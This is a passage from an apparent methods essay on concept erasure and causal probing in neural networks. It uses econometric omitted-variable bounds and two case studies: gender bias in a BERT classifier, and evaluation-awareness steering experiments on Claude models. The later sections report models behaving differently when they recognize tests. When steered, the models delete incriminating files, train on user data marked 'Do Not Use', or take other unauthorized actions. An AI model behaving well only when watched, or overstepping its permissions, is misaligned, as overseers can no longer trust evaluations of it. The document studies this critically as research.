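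However, replacement doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts. In the running example with z equal to 1 or −1, suppose the researcher shifts each state toward the other class by the full difference between the class averages. The edit subtracts 2z from the first number and 1.2z from the second. A readout that uses only w changes by a mean square of 1.44, four times as much as after removal. A readout that uses only z changes by 4.00, also four times as much, so the false positive is as large relative to a true positive as it was after removal.

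Choosing the replacement by its effect on the output can also mislead. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that needs no probe. To make a singular subject plural, it moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". The paper reports better reliability than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. But at the last layer, this direction is the difference between the readout's weights for the two words. The same method could make a model replace "is" with an unrelated word such as "banana", so a change in the predicted verb is not evidence that the model relies on number. With such an edit, only a separate measurement of the concept can be informative.

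Human rewriting provides a check that doesn't depend on probes or the model's output weights. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, compares estimates of a concept's effect with how a model's output changes when people edit restaurant reviews to change that concept. A researcher could check an erasure the same way. If the word is visible and the readout uses only w, erasing z suggests an effect of 0.6 per unit. But replacing a determiner with another kind of word of the same length leaves the output unchanged, so the estimate is wrong. The check requires careful rewriting, because an editor who makes the service sound worse may also make the review longer or angrier.

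### Keeping only the concept

*Mnestic probing*, from the Greek for memory, keeps the concept and deletes everything else. Rozanova and colleagues developed it after erasure gave implausible results on a task whose logic they knew.

The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one phrase. For example, "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not imply "no animals bark". The right answer depends on exactly two features, the relation between the phrases (such as whether the new one is more general) and whether the context allows a more general phrase or a more specific one.

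A model that solves this task as intended should fail without these features. But in the two best models, which were right about 80 percent of the time, erasing either feature with INLP changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. Erasing both lowered accuracy by 1.67 points in one model and raised it slightly in the other. Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer itself. Accuracy fell by 16.53 points in one model but by only 1.57 in the other, where a probe's accuracy on the answer had nonetheless fallen from 78 to about 41 percent.

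They suggest that INLP removed too few directions and that the models stored the information redundantly. They also describe the readout as linear, which is hard to reconcile with the last result. A linear readout that still gets 78 percent right is itself a linear probe that can predict the answer, so the erasure would have been incomplete. RoBERTa's standard classifier contains a nonlinear layer, which may have used information that INLP's probes couldn't detect.

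For the keep-only test, Rozanova and colleagues started with only the directions from INLP's first probe and added those from later probes one round at a time. Accuracy rose sharply after a few rounds when the probes predicted the correct answer or the combination of both features, and almost as fast when they predicted the relation between the phrases. When they predicted the type of context, accuracy rose little faster than with random directions, so the test gave no clear evidence that the models rely on the type of context.

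Some sets of just three random directions restored a model's full accuracy, while other sets of three did far worse. A researcher who drew only one random set might conclude that a relevant feature is irrelevant, so this test needs many draws. Restoring more directions also tends to raise accuracy, whatever they contain, so only the comparison with random sets of the same size is meaningful.

Erasing a concept tests whether the model needs the directions that carry it, while keeping only those directions tests whether they are enough for the behavior. If the model has two copies of the concept, erasing one can leave the behavior unchanged even though the model uses the concept, but keeping either copy alone may be enough to preserve the behavior.

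With a frozen linear readout, however, the keep-only test adds no information beyond what erasure gives. In the running example, LEACE removes (z, 0.6z). Keeping only this part makes the readout, which uses only w, produce 0.6z, preserving 36 percent of the output's variance. Erasure preserves the other 64 percent. Both results follow from the correlation between z and the output, so both tests give the same false positive. The keep-only test can also move states even farther from natural ones than erasure does, since it may delete hundreds of directions at once.

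## Bound what unlabeled concepts could explain, and divide the credit

A researcher may have no labels for some concepts that occur with z and may never have thought of others. She can't hold such concepts fixed, but she can calculate how strong they would have to be to change her conclusion. Economists have two common ways of doing this, both of which start from ordinary regression results. An erasure experiment also produces these results when the readout is frozen and linear.

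### Why a stable estimate proves little

An estimate may barely change when a control variable is added because the control is noisy, as Pei and colleagues warned, or because the control is irrelevant. Suppose the readout in the running example uses only w. The researcher has no labels for w, but she has labels for the topic of the text, which is unrelated to z, w and the output. Regressing the output on z gives a coefficient of 0.60 whether or not she holds topic fixed, although the true coefficient is zero.

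The problem is visible in the regression's R², the share of the output's variance that it explains. R² stays at 0.36 when topic is added, so we learn nothing from topic about what else the model uses. Oster (2016) makes the same point with an example about wages in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*. In the example, education has no effect on wages, and two unrelated kinds of ability raise both. If one kind varies much less than the other, holding it fixed hardly changes the coefficient on education, because it explains little of the variation in wages. Oster collected 76 results from 27 well-cited economics papers that relied on stable estimates. Only two of the papers mentioned how much variance their control variables explained.

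### Scaling the movement by R²

Oster's method compares the movement in the coefficient with the movement in R². Suppose that regressing a model's output on z gives a coefficient of 0.60 and an R² of 0.30. Holding a labeled concept w fixed lowers the coefficient to 0.40 and raises R² to 0.50. Suppose also that R² would reach 0.70 if the researcher could include the unlabeled concepts. The adjusted coefficient is then

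$$0.40 - (0.60 - 0.40)\times\frac{0.70 - 0.50}{0.50 - 0.30} = 0.20.$$

Adding w raised R² by 0.20 and lowered the coefficient by 0.20. If adding the unlabeled concepts would raise R² by another 0.20, and they are related to z in the same way as w, adding them should lower the coefficient by another 0.20.

"In the same way" here means that Oster's δ is 1, an assumption called *equal selection*. δ is the slope from regressing z on the part of the output that the unlabeled concepts produce, divided by the slope from regressing z on the part that the labeled concepts produce. The method also assumes that the labeled concepts are uncorrelated with the unlabeled ones. Under these assumptions, the formula is exact with one labeled concept and usually an approximation with several. For instance, a hidden concept that has a correlation of 0.33 with z, none with w, and a coefficient of 0.52 would produce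 all the figures above.

The answer depends heavily on the ceiling for R². Oster suggests 1.3 times the R² with controls, which is 0.65 here and gives an adjusted coefficient of 0.25. She chose 1.3 because at least 90 percent of the results in a sample of randomized economics studies survive the adjustment at that value. Nothing suggests that 1.3 also suits hidden states. Oster allows a ceiling below 1 because outcomes can be measured with error and can be affected by influences that arise after everything else is determined. Neither reason applies to the output of a frozen readout, because the hidden state determines it completely. With a ceiling of 1, the adjusted coefficient changes sign, to −0.10.

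Oster tested the method by using survey data on education and wages to build a dataset with a known effect, then hiding some of the control variables. Her bounds contained the true effect in 89 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for the ordinary confidence intervals.

### What critics found

Economists often report the δ that would reduce a coefficient to zero, and treat a value above 1 as reassuring. In the example, it is 1.64. The simple formula gives 2, but it is only approximate when δ differs from 1. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that a much smaller δ may be enough to reverse the sign, because the bias can jump from one side of zero to the other without passing through it. In the paper's main application, a study of social clubs and the rise of the Nazi party, it took a δ of −32 to make the coefficient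 exactly zero, but only 0.586 to make it negative.

Masten and Poirier prove that the δ needed for a sign change is never above 1, so by the usual standard no result has a secure sign. In the example with w, 0.20 is the only coefficient consistent with the data when δ is exactly 1. When δ is 1.01, both 0.198 and about −139 are consistent with the data, though the second would require a hidden concept almost indistinguishable from z whose effect nearly cancels that of z. Masten and Poirier suggest excluding such values by limiting how large the bias may be, but the researcher then has to defend the limit.

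A second objection, from Cinelli and Hazlett's *Making sense of sensitivity* (2020), is that δ depends on how the concepts affect the outcome as well as on how they relate to z. If a hidden concept is half as strongly related to both z and the outcome as the labeled one is, the two halves cancel and δ is still 1. Most readers would assume that "equal selection" means the two concepts are equally related to z, but here they are not.

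Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, propose a test for measures of this kind. If a researcher observes a random half of a large set of variables, the measure should be close to 1. The version of δ that Oster recommends when observed and hidden variables are correlated can instead approach any number. A measure from Cinelli and Hazlett, based on shares of variance, passes the test, though the proof covers only variables that are all weakly and equally correlated.

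Despite these criticisms, *Synthesizing the Counterfactual* (2026), a study of palliative care and depression in patients' spouses, uses the 1.3 rule and a threshold of 1 for δ. For an erasure study, I would report the adjusted coefficient over a range of ceilings and values of δ.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett ask how much variance a hidden concept would have to explain. Their starting point is the *partial R²* of z with the output, the share of the output's remaining variance that z explains once the labeled concepts are fixed. Call it R², and let f² = R²/(1 − R²). The *robustness value* is

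$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

A partial R² of 0.10 gives f² = 0.111 and a robustness value of about 0.28. A hidden concept could then reduce the coefficient on z to zero if it explained 28 percent of the remaining variance in both z and the output, but not if it explained less than 28 percent of both.

The formula comes from the omitted variable formula, rewritten in shares of variance. Suppose the hidden concept explains a share a of what remains in z and a share b of what remains in the output after z is also fixed. It eliminates the coefficient when

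$$\frac{a\,b}{1-a} = f^2.$$

Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives the robustness value. Setting b to 1 gives a = R², so a concept that explained all of the remaining variance in the output would need to explain only 10 percent of the remaining variance in z.

Both calculations allow the hidden and labeled concepts to be correlated. The bounds cover several hidden concepts acting together, even nonlinearly, although they may then overstate the bias. Unlike a t-statistic, the bounds don't become more reassuring as the sample grows. Cinelli and Hazlett's software, *sensemakr*, computes them from standard regression results.

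A false positive can still have a high robustness value. When the readout uses only w and the researcher has no labels for w, the partial R² of z is 0.36 and the robustness value is 0.52. Although w explains only 36 percent of the variance in z, well below 52 percent, it explains all of the remaining variance in the output, which is just enough to reduce the coefficient to zero.

A hidden variable that explains all the remaining variation in the outcome is an extreme case in economics, but one always exists in a network with a linear readout, because the output is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If we count that sum as a concept and hold it fixed, the coefficient on z is zero for any model, even one that uses nothing but z. The calculation therefore can't rule out every possible concept as an explanation for a finding, and the researcher has to say which unlabeled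 concepts she considers plausible and how strong they might be.

Cinelli and Hazlett make such an argument in their study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more favorable to peace. The robustness value is 13.9 percent, and the partial R² is 2.2 percent. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain 12 percent of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1 percent of the remaining variance in injury, which isn't enough to eliminate the estimate. This is reassuring because the attackers knew little about individual villagers apart from their gender. A researcher who compares a hidden concept with word length needs a similar reason to think that length is among the strongest influences.

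Using a labeled variable's observed strength as a benchmark can understate how much an equally strong hidden variable would change an estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a labeled and a hidden variable that were equally strong and unrelated to each other, with a supposed cause that had no effect. The labeled variable's observed partial R² values implied that a hidden variable of the same strength would lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.31, when the true value was zero. Leaving out the hidden variable had distorted the labeled variable's apparent strength, so they derive corrected bounds.

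### Getting the numbers from erasures

With a frozen linear readout, a researcher can measure almost everything these methods need by erasing concepts with oracle LEACE. These translations follow from the earlier formulas, not from a published erasure study. The last column continues the example in which the coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.40, with z scaled to a variance of 1.

| Quantity | Measurement | Example |
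|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on z alone | Slope of the output's change on z after full erasure of z | 0.60 |
| R² with z alone | Share of the output's variance that this erasure changes | 0.30 |
| Coefficient with w fixed | Slope of the output's change on z⊥ after partial removal | 0.40 |
| R² with z and w | Share of the output's variance changed by erasing z and w together | 0.50 |
| Partial R² of z | Mean squared change after partial removal, divided by the output variance left after erasing w | 0.19 |
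| Ceiling for R² | No direct measurement | 1 if every unlabeled influence counts |

The partial R² of 0.19 gives a robustness value of 0.38. The two methods can also describe the same hidden concept. With a ceiling of 0.70, the concept that would reduce the coefficient to zero has a δ of 1.64 in Oster's terms. In Cinelli and Hazlett's terms, it explains 36 percent of the remaining variance in z and 40 percent of the remaining variance in the output.

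The translation is untested where erasure is most useful. After an edit in a middle layer, the changes in output are no longer regression coefficients, and nobody has shown that the bounds still hold. The table also doesn't cover drops in accuracy, so the researcher should use the model's scores. If the hidden concept is a mediator, the bound applies only to the direct effect of z.

She could test the method the way Oster did, by hiding labels she has. If she has labels for length, frequency and topic, she can hide each one in turn, calculate the bounds from the other two, and check whether the bounds contain the estimate that uses all three. If they often don't, she has a good reason not to use the method. Even if they usually do, that wouldn't prove that the bounds cover concepts nobody has labeled.

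### Bounds for text and language models

Researchers have already applied omitted variable bounds to language, though not to erasure. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, estimate how one feature of a text, such as internet slang, affects its readers when the rest of the text is held to the same distribution. They have to summarize the rest of the text in numbers, and whatever the summary leaves out can bias the estimate. Their bound is

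$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting readers' responses from the feature and the summary. They also determine ν, which grows when the feature's presence is almost fully predictable from the summary, because there are then few similar texts to compare. The researcher has to choose C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted information would add to predictions of the responses and of the feature, respectively.

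A more detailed summary tends to lower σ but raise ν. Partial removal has a similar tradeoff, because holding more concepts fixed leaves less of z to remove.

Lin and colleagues tried their method on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial provided the true difference between them. Most of the summaries gave estimates with the right sign, but every confidence interval included zero. To judge one of the better estimates, they dropped relevant word categories, such as exercise, and measured how much predictive power was lost. Omitted information of that strength would not have changed the estimate's sign, and neither would a loss as large as the one from masking drug names and body weights. The estimate was thus fairly robust to omitted variables but statistically uncertain, and an erasure study should also report the two separately.

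Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use the same kind of bound to predict how a model will perform on unfamiliar text. They compared GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition math problems with its results on altered versions. A standard adjustment for the differences between the two sets predicted better performance than the model achieved. They then increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the bound matched the model's real performance. The required strength was much larger when the alterations changed the logic of a problem than when they left it intact. These results don't validate the bounds for erasure, because the omitted variables here are differences between problems that a text representation fails to capture, while in an erasure study they are concepts that the hidden state contains but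 nobody has labeled.

### Whichever concept goes first gets the credit

Labels for every concept still don't settle how much of a model's behavior each one accounts for. Take the running example with equal weights:

$$y = 0.5z + 0.5w.$$

When z and w have a correlation of 0.6, the output has a variance of 0.80. Erasing z with LEACE changes the output by a mean square of (0.5 + 0.3)² = 0.64, or 80 percent of the variance. Erasing w from what is left removes the other 0.16, or 20 percent. If w is erased first, it accounts for 80 percent and z for 20. Two researchers could therefore correctly report that different concepts explain most of this network's behavior, because they erased the concepts in a different order.

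Gelbach's *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016) addresses a version of this problem that arises when economists add control variables one at a time. *How much do Covariates Matter?*, py-econometrics' software guide to his method, uses the example of the wage gap between men and women, part of which may reflect differences in education, experience and industry. If these variables are correlated, how much each one appears to reduce the gap depends on the order in which the economist adds them.

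Gelbach's solution is to estimate the full regression once and apply the omitted variable formula to each variable separately. The contribution of a variable w_j to the movement in the coefficient on z is

$$(\text{slope of } w_j \text{ on } z)\times(\text{coefficient on } w_j \text{ in the full regression}).$$

These contributions add up to the whole movement, and no order is involved.

Suppose the researcher also has labels for word frequency, which the readout ignores. Frequency has a correlation of 0.6 with z and 0.8 with w. With nothing held fixed, the coefficient on z is 0.80. Adding frequency first lowers it to 0.59, and adding length then lowers it to 0.50, so frequency seems to explain about two thirds of the drop. If length is added first, the coefficient falls to 0.50 immediately and frequency explains none of the drop. Gelbach's formula attributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to length and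 0.6 × 0 = 0 to frequency, which is correct because the readout uses length and ignores frequency.

For an erasure study, this shows why full erasure gives z a slope of 0.80 when the readout's weight on z is 0.50, and which correlated concepts account for the difference. It can't show how much unlabeled concepts contribute, or whether a correlated concept is a confounder or a mediator. It also divides the change in a coefficient, whereas the 80 and 20 percent figures are shares of variance.

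The variance doesn't divide cleanly between the two concepts. Removing only the part of z that w can't predict lowers the output's variance by 0.16, and the same is true of the part of w that z can't predict. That leaves 0.48 of the 0.80. Of this, 0.30 arises because z and w tend to push the output in the same direction for the same words. The remaining 0.18 is the part of each concept's own contribution that the other concept can predict, 0.09 for each. If the researcher erases one concept and then the other, the first erasure removes all of the 0.48, whichever concept it targets.

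She could average over the two erasure orders, which gives each concept 0.40. That seems fair here, but the same rule gives z 18 percent of the credit when the readout uses only w. The shared part can also be negative. If the output is 0.6z − w, erasing z first changes nothing, but erasing it after w removes 36 percent of the variance.

The shared part depends on the text as well as the network. On text where z and w are unrelated, the same readout with weights of 0.5 has an output variance of 0.50, of which each concept contributes 0.25 and nothing is shared. The weights are the same on both texts, so they don't determine the split on their own. A researcher who has labels for both concepts should report the weights, the two separate contributions of 0.16, the shared 0.48, and the correlation between the concepts in her text.

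## Two published claims judged step by step

The first claim concerns a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. The biographies have labels, the readout is linear and the eraser has known properties, so a reader can check most of the steps on paper. The second claim is that language models behave well partly because they recognize tests. For this claim, nobody has reliable labels for the concept, and the readout is the rest of a large model.

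### Gender in an occupation classifier

In the *LEACE* experiment on biographies, a logistic regression classifier predicts a person's profession from a single hidden state at BERT's last layer.

Belrose and colleagues measured bias as the gap between the true positive rates for women and men in each profession. For nursing, the true positive rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier identifies as nurses. To get a single figure, they squared the gaps, averaged the squares over all professions and took the square root. They also computed the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

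| States and classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original states | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| Gender erased, classifier frozen | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | Not given |

The paper describes the last two classifiers as both fitted to the erased states. Fitting the same classifier twice to the same states should not give different results, so the researchers presumably trained the first one on the original states and did not retrain it after the erasure.

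Belrose and colleagues wanted to reduce bias, but their results could also be read as evidence that the classifier uses gender to predict profession. The experiment can only test whether the classifier uses the gender information in BERT's last hidden state. If an earlier layer has already used the word "she" to make a biography's representation more like a nurse's, that is reliance by BERT, not by the classifier.

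The gap compares women and men in the same profession. But Belrose and colleagues fitted the eraser to the biographies from all professions together, so it also removes average differences between women's and men's professions.

The erasure was complete for linear probes, so women and men had the same average score for every profession. But gender can still be readable within a profession. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, with women making up 80 percent of the nurses and 20 percent of the surgeons. Let z be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let w be 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Their correlation is 0.6, as in the running example, so LEACE turns (z, w) into (0, w − 0.6z):

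| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | −1.6 | −0.4 |

This number averages zero for both women and men, but anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from it. Female nurses now look less like nurses than male nurses do. Before the erasure, a classifier that used only w would have treated all nurses alike, so here the erasure creates a bias opposite to the stereotype.

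Some reversal of this kind is hard to avoid. After the erasure, women and men have the same average score for "nurse". Actual nurses, most of whom are women, still score higher than other people. The averages can match only if women tend to score lower than men in the same profession.

This makes the fall in the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 harder to interpret. If the classifier's output is β_z z + β_w w, the difference between women and men in the same profession is 2β_z before the erasure and −1.2β_w afterward. If β_z is 0.6 and β_w is 1, the difference goes from 1.2 to −1.2, and a measure based on squares would show no change. In the real data, the correlation with the share of women stayed positive, which suggests that most of the remaining bias was the old bias in a weaker form. There is no such figure for the refitted classifier, so its gap of 0.158 could be the old bias returning, a new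 one in the other direction, or a mixture.

Refitting recovered 0.8 of the two points of lost accuracy, so that part of the loss arose because the old weights did not suit the edited states. The other 1.2 points reflect information about profession that a linear classifier can no longer get from the states. Neither part measures reliance on gender. Even a classifier that gives gender no weight loses some of w. A classifier that uses gender might lose little accuracy, because gender would matter only for biographies that are otherwise ambiguous.

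The gap before erasure is arguably better evidence of reliance than anything afterward. In the example, it equals 2β_z, which depends only on the weight in question. But in real biographies, women and men in the same profession may differ in other ways. For example, female physicians might more often be pediatricians, and a classifier could miss more of them because it has learned to associate physicians with surgery.

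### Why refitting brought the gap back

Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The new classifier's use of gender information left within professions can't fully explain this, because refitting would have changed nothing if both classifiers had used ordinary least squares on the same biographies. The original classifier's errors would have been uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the hidden state, including those that survive the edit. Since the part of its output that LEACE removes is also uncorrelated with the edited state, the frozen weights would already have been the best ones.

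So the rebound must depend on a difference between the actual classifier and least squares, such as its logistic loss or a penalty on large weights. Uncertain cases influence a logistic regression's weights much more than clear cases do, and the erasure changes which biographies are uncertain, as it did with the female nurses above. The new weights may then draw on leftover traces of gender, or on content such as medical specialty that differs between women and men within a profession but not across the whole collection. LEACE would not remove such content. In either case, 0.158 reflects what a new classifier can do with the edited states and provides little evidence about what the original classifier relied on.

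Every biography has a profession label, so the researchers could have held profession fixed in the eraser too, using partial removal. All nurses in the example would then have the same edited state. If the difference between women and men varies by profession, one direction will not be enough, and the researchers would need up to one for each profession.

The gender experiment also has no comparison erasure. Erasing one random direction would probably have had no effect, so a better comparison would be to erase another binary property that is as closely related to profession as gender is, such as whether the biography mentions a university. If that reduced the gap as much, the reduction would not be specific to gender. Bounds on unlabeled concepts cannot yet be computed, because they require the classifier's scores and the paper reports only accuracies and rates.

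The experiment supports the claim that much of the frozen classifier's unequal treatment of women and men depends on the direction in which their biographies differ on average. It does not show how much of this is due to gender itself. It also does not show that the erased states are safe to train on, because the refitted classifier treated women and men nearly as unequally as the original did. Swapping the names and pronouns in each biography and rerunning the original classifier is the check that would change this verdict most, because it changes a person's apparent gender while leaving their profession, specialty and career as they were.

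### Whether language models behave well because they recognize tests

Developers test models on scenarios that invite misbehavior, and the models often write that a scenario looks like a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. If good behavior depends on recognizing a test, test results overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

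Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an experiment on this question. It used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states or subtracts one from them. Anthropic chose fourteen vectors to subtract. Ten were features, which are directions that an automatic method finds in the hidden states and that researchers label by looking at the text that activates them. Each of the other four was the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario."

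The main test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more than 80 percent of the time and never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the fourteen vectors made it mention testing less. Some also led it to take misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. Ten random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios without steering.

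Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both also included automated audits, in which another model plays out a conversation and scores the behavior.

| Model | Comparison edit | Audits | Staged scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Random features | Several vectors raised misaligned behavior, the strongest by more than random features did | At most 8–9% on one set, a few percent on another, 0 on a third |
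| Claude Opus 4.5 | Random features | Modest increase, with a weaker one from random features | No change on two sets, a slight increase on a third |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pairs of neutral sentences | Moderate increase from one vector out of four | Near zero on all three sets |

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior is partly conditioned on evaluation awareness. This is a claim about a total effect in these scenarios. The experiments don't hold anything fixed inside the model, but they do keep the text of each scenario fixed. That improves on comparing obvious tests with realistic ones, which differ in many other ways.

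### Was the suppression complete?

Subtracting the same vector from every hidden state erases no information at that layer. All the states shift by the same amount, so a probe with an adjusted threshold could tell tests from ordinary conversations as well as before. For every prompt, steering gives the later layers states that are less typical of a test, which is closer to replacing a concept than to removing it.

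Anthropic used a second model, which describes hidden states in words, to check how much awareness of being tested remained in Claude Opus 4.6 after steering. In a scenario that invites blackmail, steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though the rate stayed fairly high. The measure may exaggerate what remained, because it counted a response as aware if the description for any of 50 sampled words suggested testing. If the descriptions wrongly suggested testing for 2 percent of words, and these errors were independent, the measure would count 64 percent of unaware responses as aware.

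*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that steering is complete. It studies a model with a planted dependence on evaluation, which produces a particular marker much more often when its prompt is framed as an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, while steering the hidden states worked less well.

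Unchanged results are therefore weak evidence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either steered model. The staged scenarios for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar result. Both findings could mean that the model's behavior doesn't depend on recognizing tests, or that the model still recognized them despite the suppression.

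### What else the vectors carry

Only two of the fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from prompts that contrast being tested with not being tested. Eight concern fiction, hypothetical situations or imagination, and others have labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Machine-generated text". The "Fake or suspicious content" vector had some of the broadest effects in the audits. When Anthropic suppressed it, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", while writing that this violated the rules.

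A model may refuse an odd request because it looks like a test or because it looks like a scam. If one vector carries both test recognition (z) and suspicion of harm (w), suppressing that vector will make the model more compliant even if the model never behaves differently in tests. This is the false positive from the running example.

Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors could mix awareness with alignment. It considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behavior. This supports how the researchers chose the vectors, but it doesn't show what the vectors contain. The prompts that contrast determiners with other words don't mention word length either, yet the resulting vector could still encode it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic offers a more specific alternative, that wondering about tests may be part of how the model recognizes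 misuse, in which case the model would also do it in real use.

Other work suggests that such concepts are hard to separate. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model toward sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it toward scheming. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the largest increase in misaligned behavior came from a vector for sensitivity to monitoring. A model can also be sensitive to monitoring in real use.

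Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They studied QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, and measured how often it refused harmful requests. They found neurons whose activity differed between sentences about testing and the other sentences in the same reasoning, then fixed each neuron at its average activity in the other sentences. This nearly eliminated mentions of testing. Refusals hardly changed when they fixed 1,000 neurons, but fell when they fixed more.

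On questions where the model never mentioned testing, with or without the edit, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 54.5 percent. The removal of sentences about testing therefore can't explain the fall.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the edit but kept the part of each layer's output that lies along a known direction for refusal. Mentions of testing stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals came back. They divided the total fall in refusals as follows, with ranges that cover different numbers of neurons:

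| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing text about testing | 4–10% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |
| The neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction | 48–57% |

The experiment doesn't show whether the contribution in the last row is a mediator or a confounder, so subtracting it as the correlated concept may be a mistake. If the neuron responds to signs of a test and pushes the model toward refusal, its contribution is a mediator, because this is one way in which recognizing a test could cause refusal. If the neuron responds to harmful content instead, it is a confounder.

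The shares therefore give only a wide range for how much of the fall awareness explains. It explains at most about half if the neurons' contribution to refusal is a confounder, but could explain all of it if that contribution is a mediator. There is no useful lower limit, because the middle row includes any other internal change. Feng and colleagues also note that their refusal directions don't capture every direction that affects refusal, so some of the middle row may belong in the last row.

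### How strong the comparisons are

The random edits make it unlikely that steering alone explains the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they are weaker evidence than they look. With ten random features, the p-value for any single vector can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. The evidence is stronger when the vectors are taken together. If seven of the fourteen had produced misaligned actions and none of the ten random features had, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. However, the system card doesn't give the number of vectors that produced misaligned actions, and the vectors for fiction probably overlap, so they aren't independent.

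The random features were also matched in size only to the ten chosen features, not to the four vectors from contrasting prompts. Anthropic did not standardize those vectors, so one of them might have had a stronger effect because it was larger. The neutral sentence pairs used for Claude Opus 4.6, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, are a fairer comparison for vectors of this type. In Claude Opus 4.5, random features did increase misaligned behavior. Anthropic attributes part of the effect there to steering itself, which pushes the model into unfamiliar states.

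None of these comparisons suppresses a correlated concept. Anthropic could have suppressed refusal, because it had already built vectors for it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. It used those vectors on both Opus models, but only to check whether the models were hiding their knowledge of biology. Suppressing refusal during the audits would have shown whether losing caution produces the same pattern as losing test awareness.

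Newer evidence shows that awareness of being tested doesn't guarantee good behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses verbal descriptions of hidden states to look for unspoken awareness. In some transcripts where the model appeared to recognize a test, it behaved well, and in others it took an unauthorized action anyway. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had selected them because its monitoring flagged them as concerning. They don't show how often awareness and good behavior go together.

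### What the suppression experiments support

Suppressing directions related to testing, fiction and suspicion makes some models behave somewhat worse in some tests, usually by more than random edits do. In the newer Claude models, the main change is more cooperation with misuse, and results on several other tests didn't change. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it likewise described the behavioral effects of evaluation awareness so far as "only modest". The experiments don't establish whether models behave better because they recognize a test or because they notice that a request is suspicious or harmful. They also can't rule out a larger effect, because suppression was incomplete.

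The most valuable missing check is to run the same suppression on harmful requests from real users. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic's alternative explanation should not be difficult to test, and this check would test it. The edit would have to set each direction to its usual value in harmless conversations, much as Feng and colleagues do with neurons. Subtracting a constant would shift every conversation, whether or not the model represented it as a possible test.

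If suppressing the directions makes the model cooperate with more of the real harmful requests, those directions also support good behavior in ordinary use, and the increase in misaligned behavior during tests is not a sign that the tests are misleading. If the model behaves the same toward real users but worse in tests, the case that test results overstate its alignment is much stronger.
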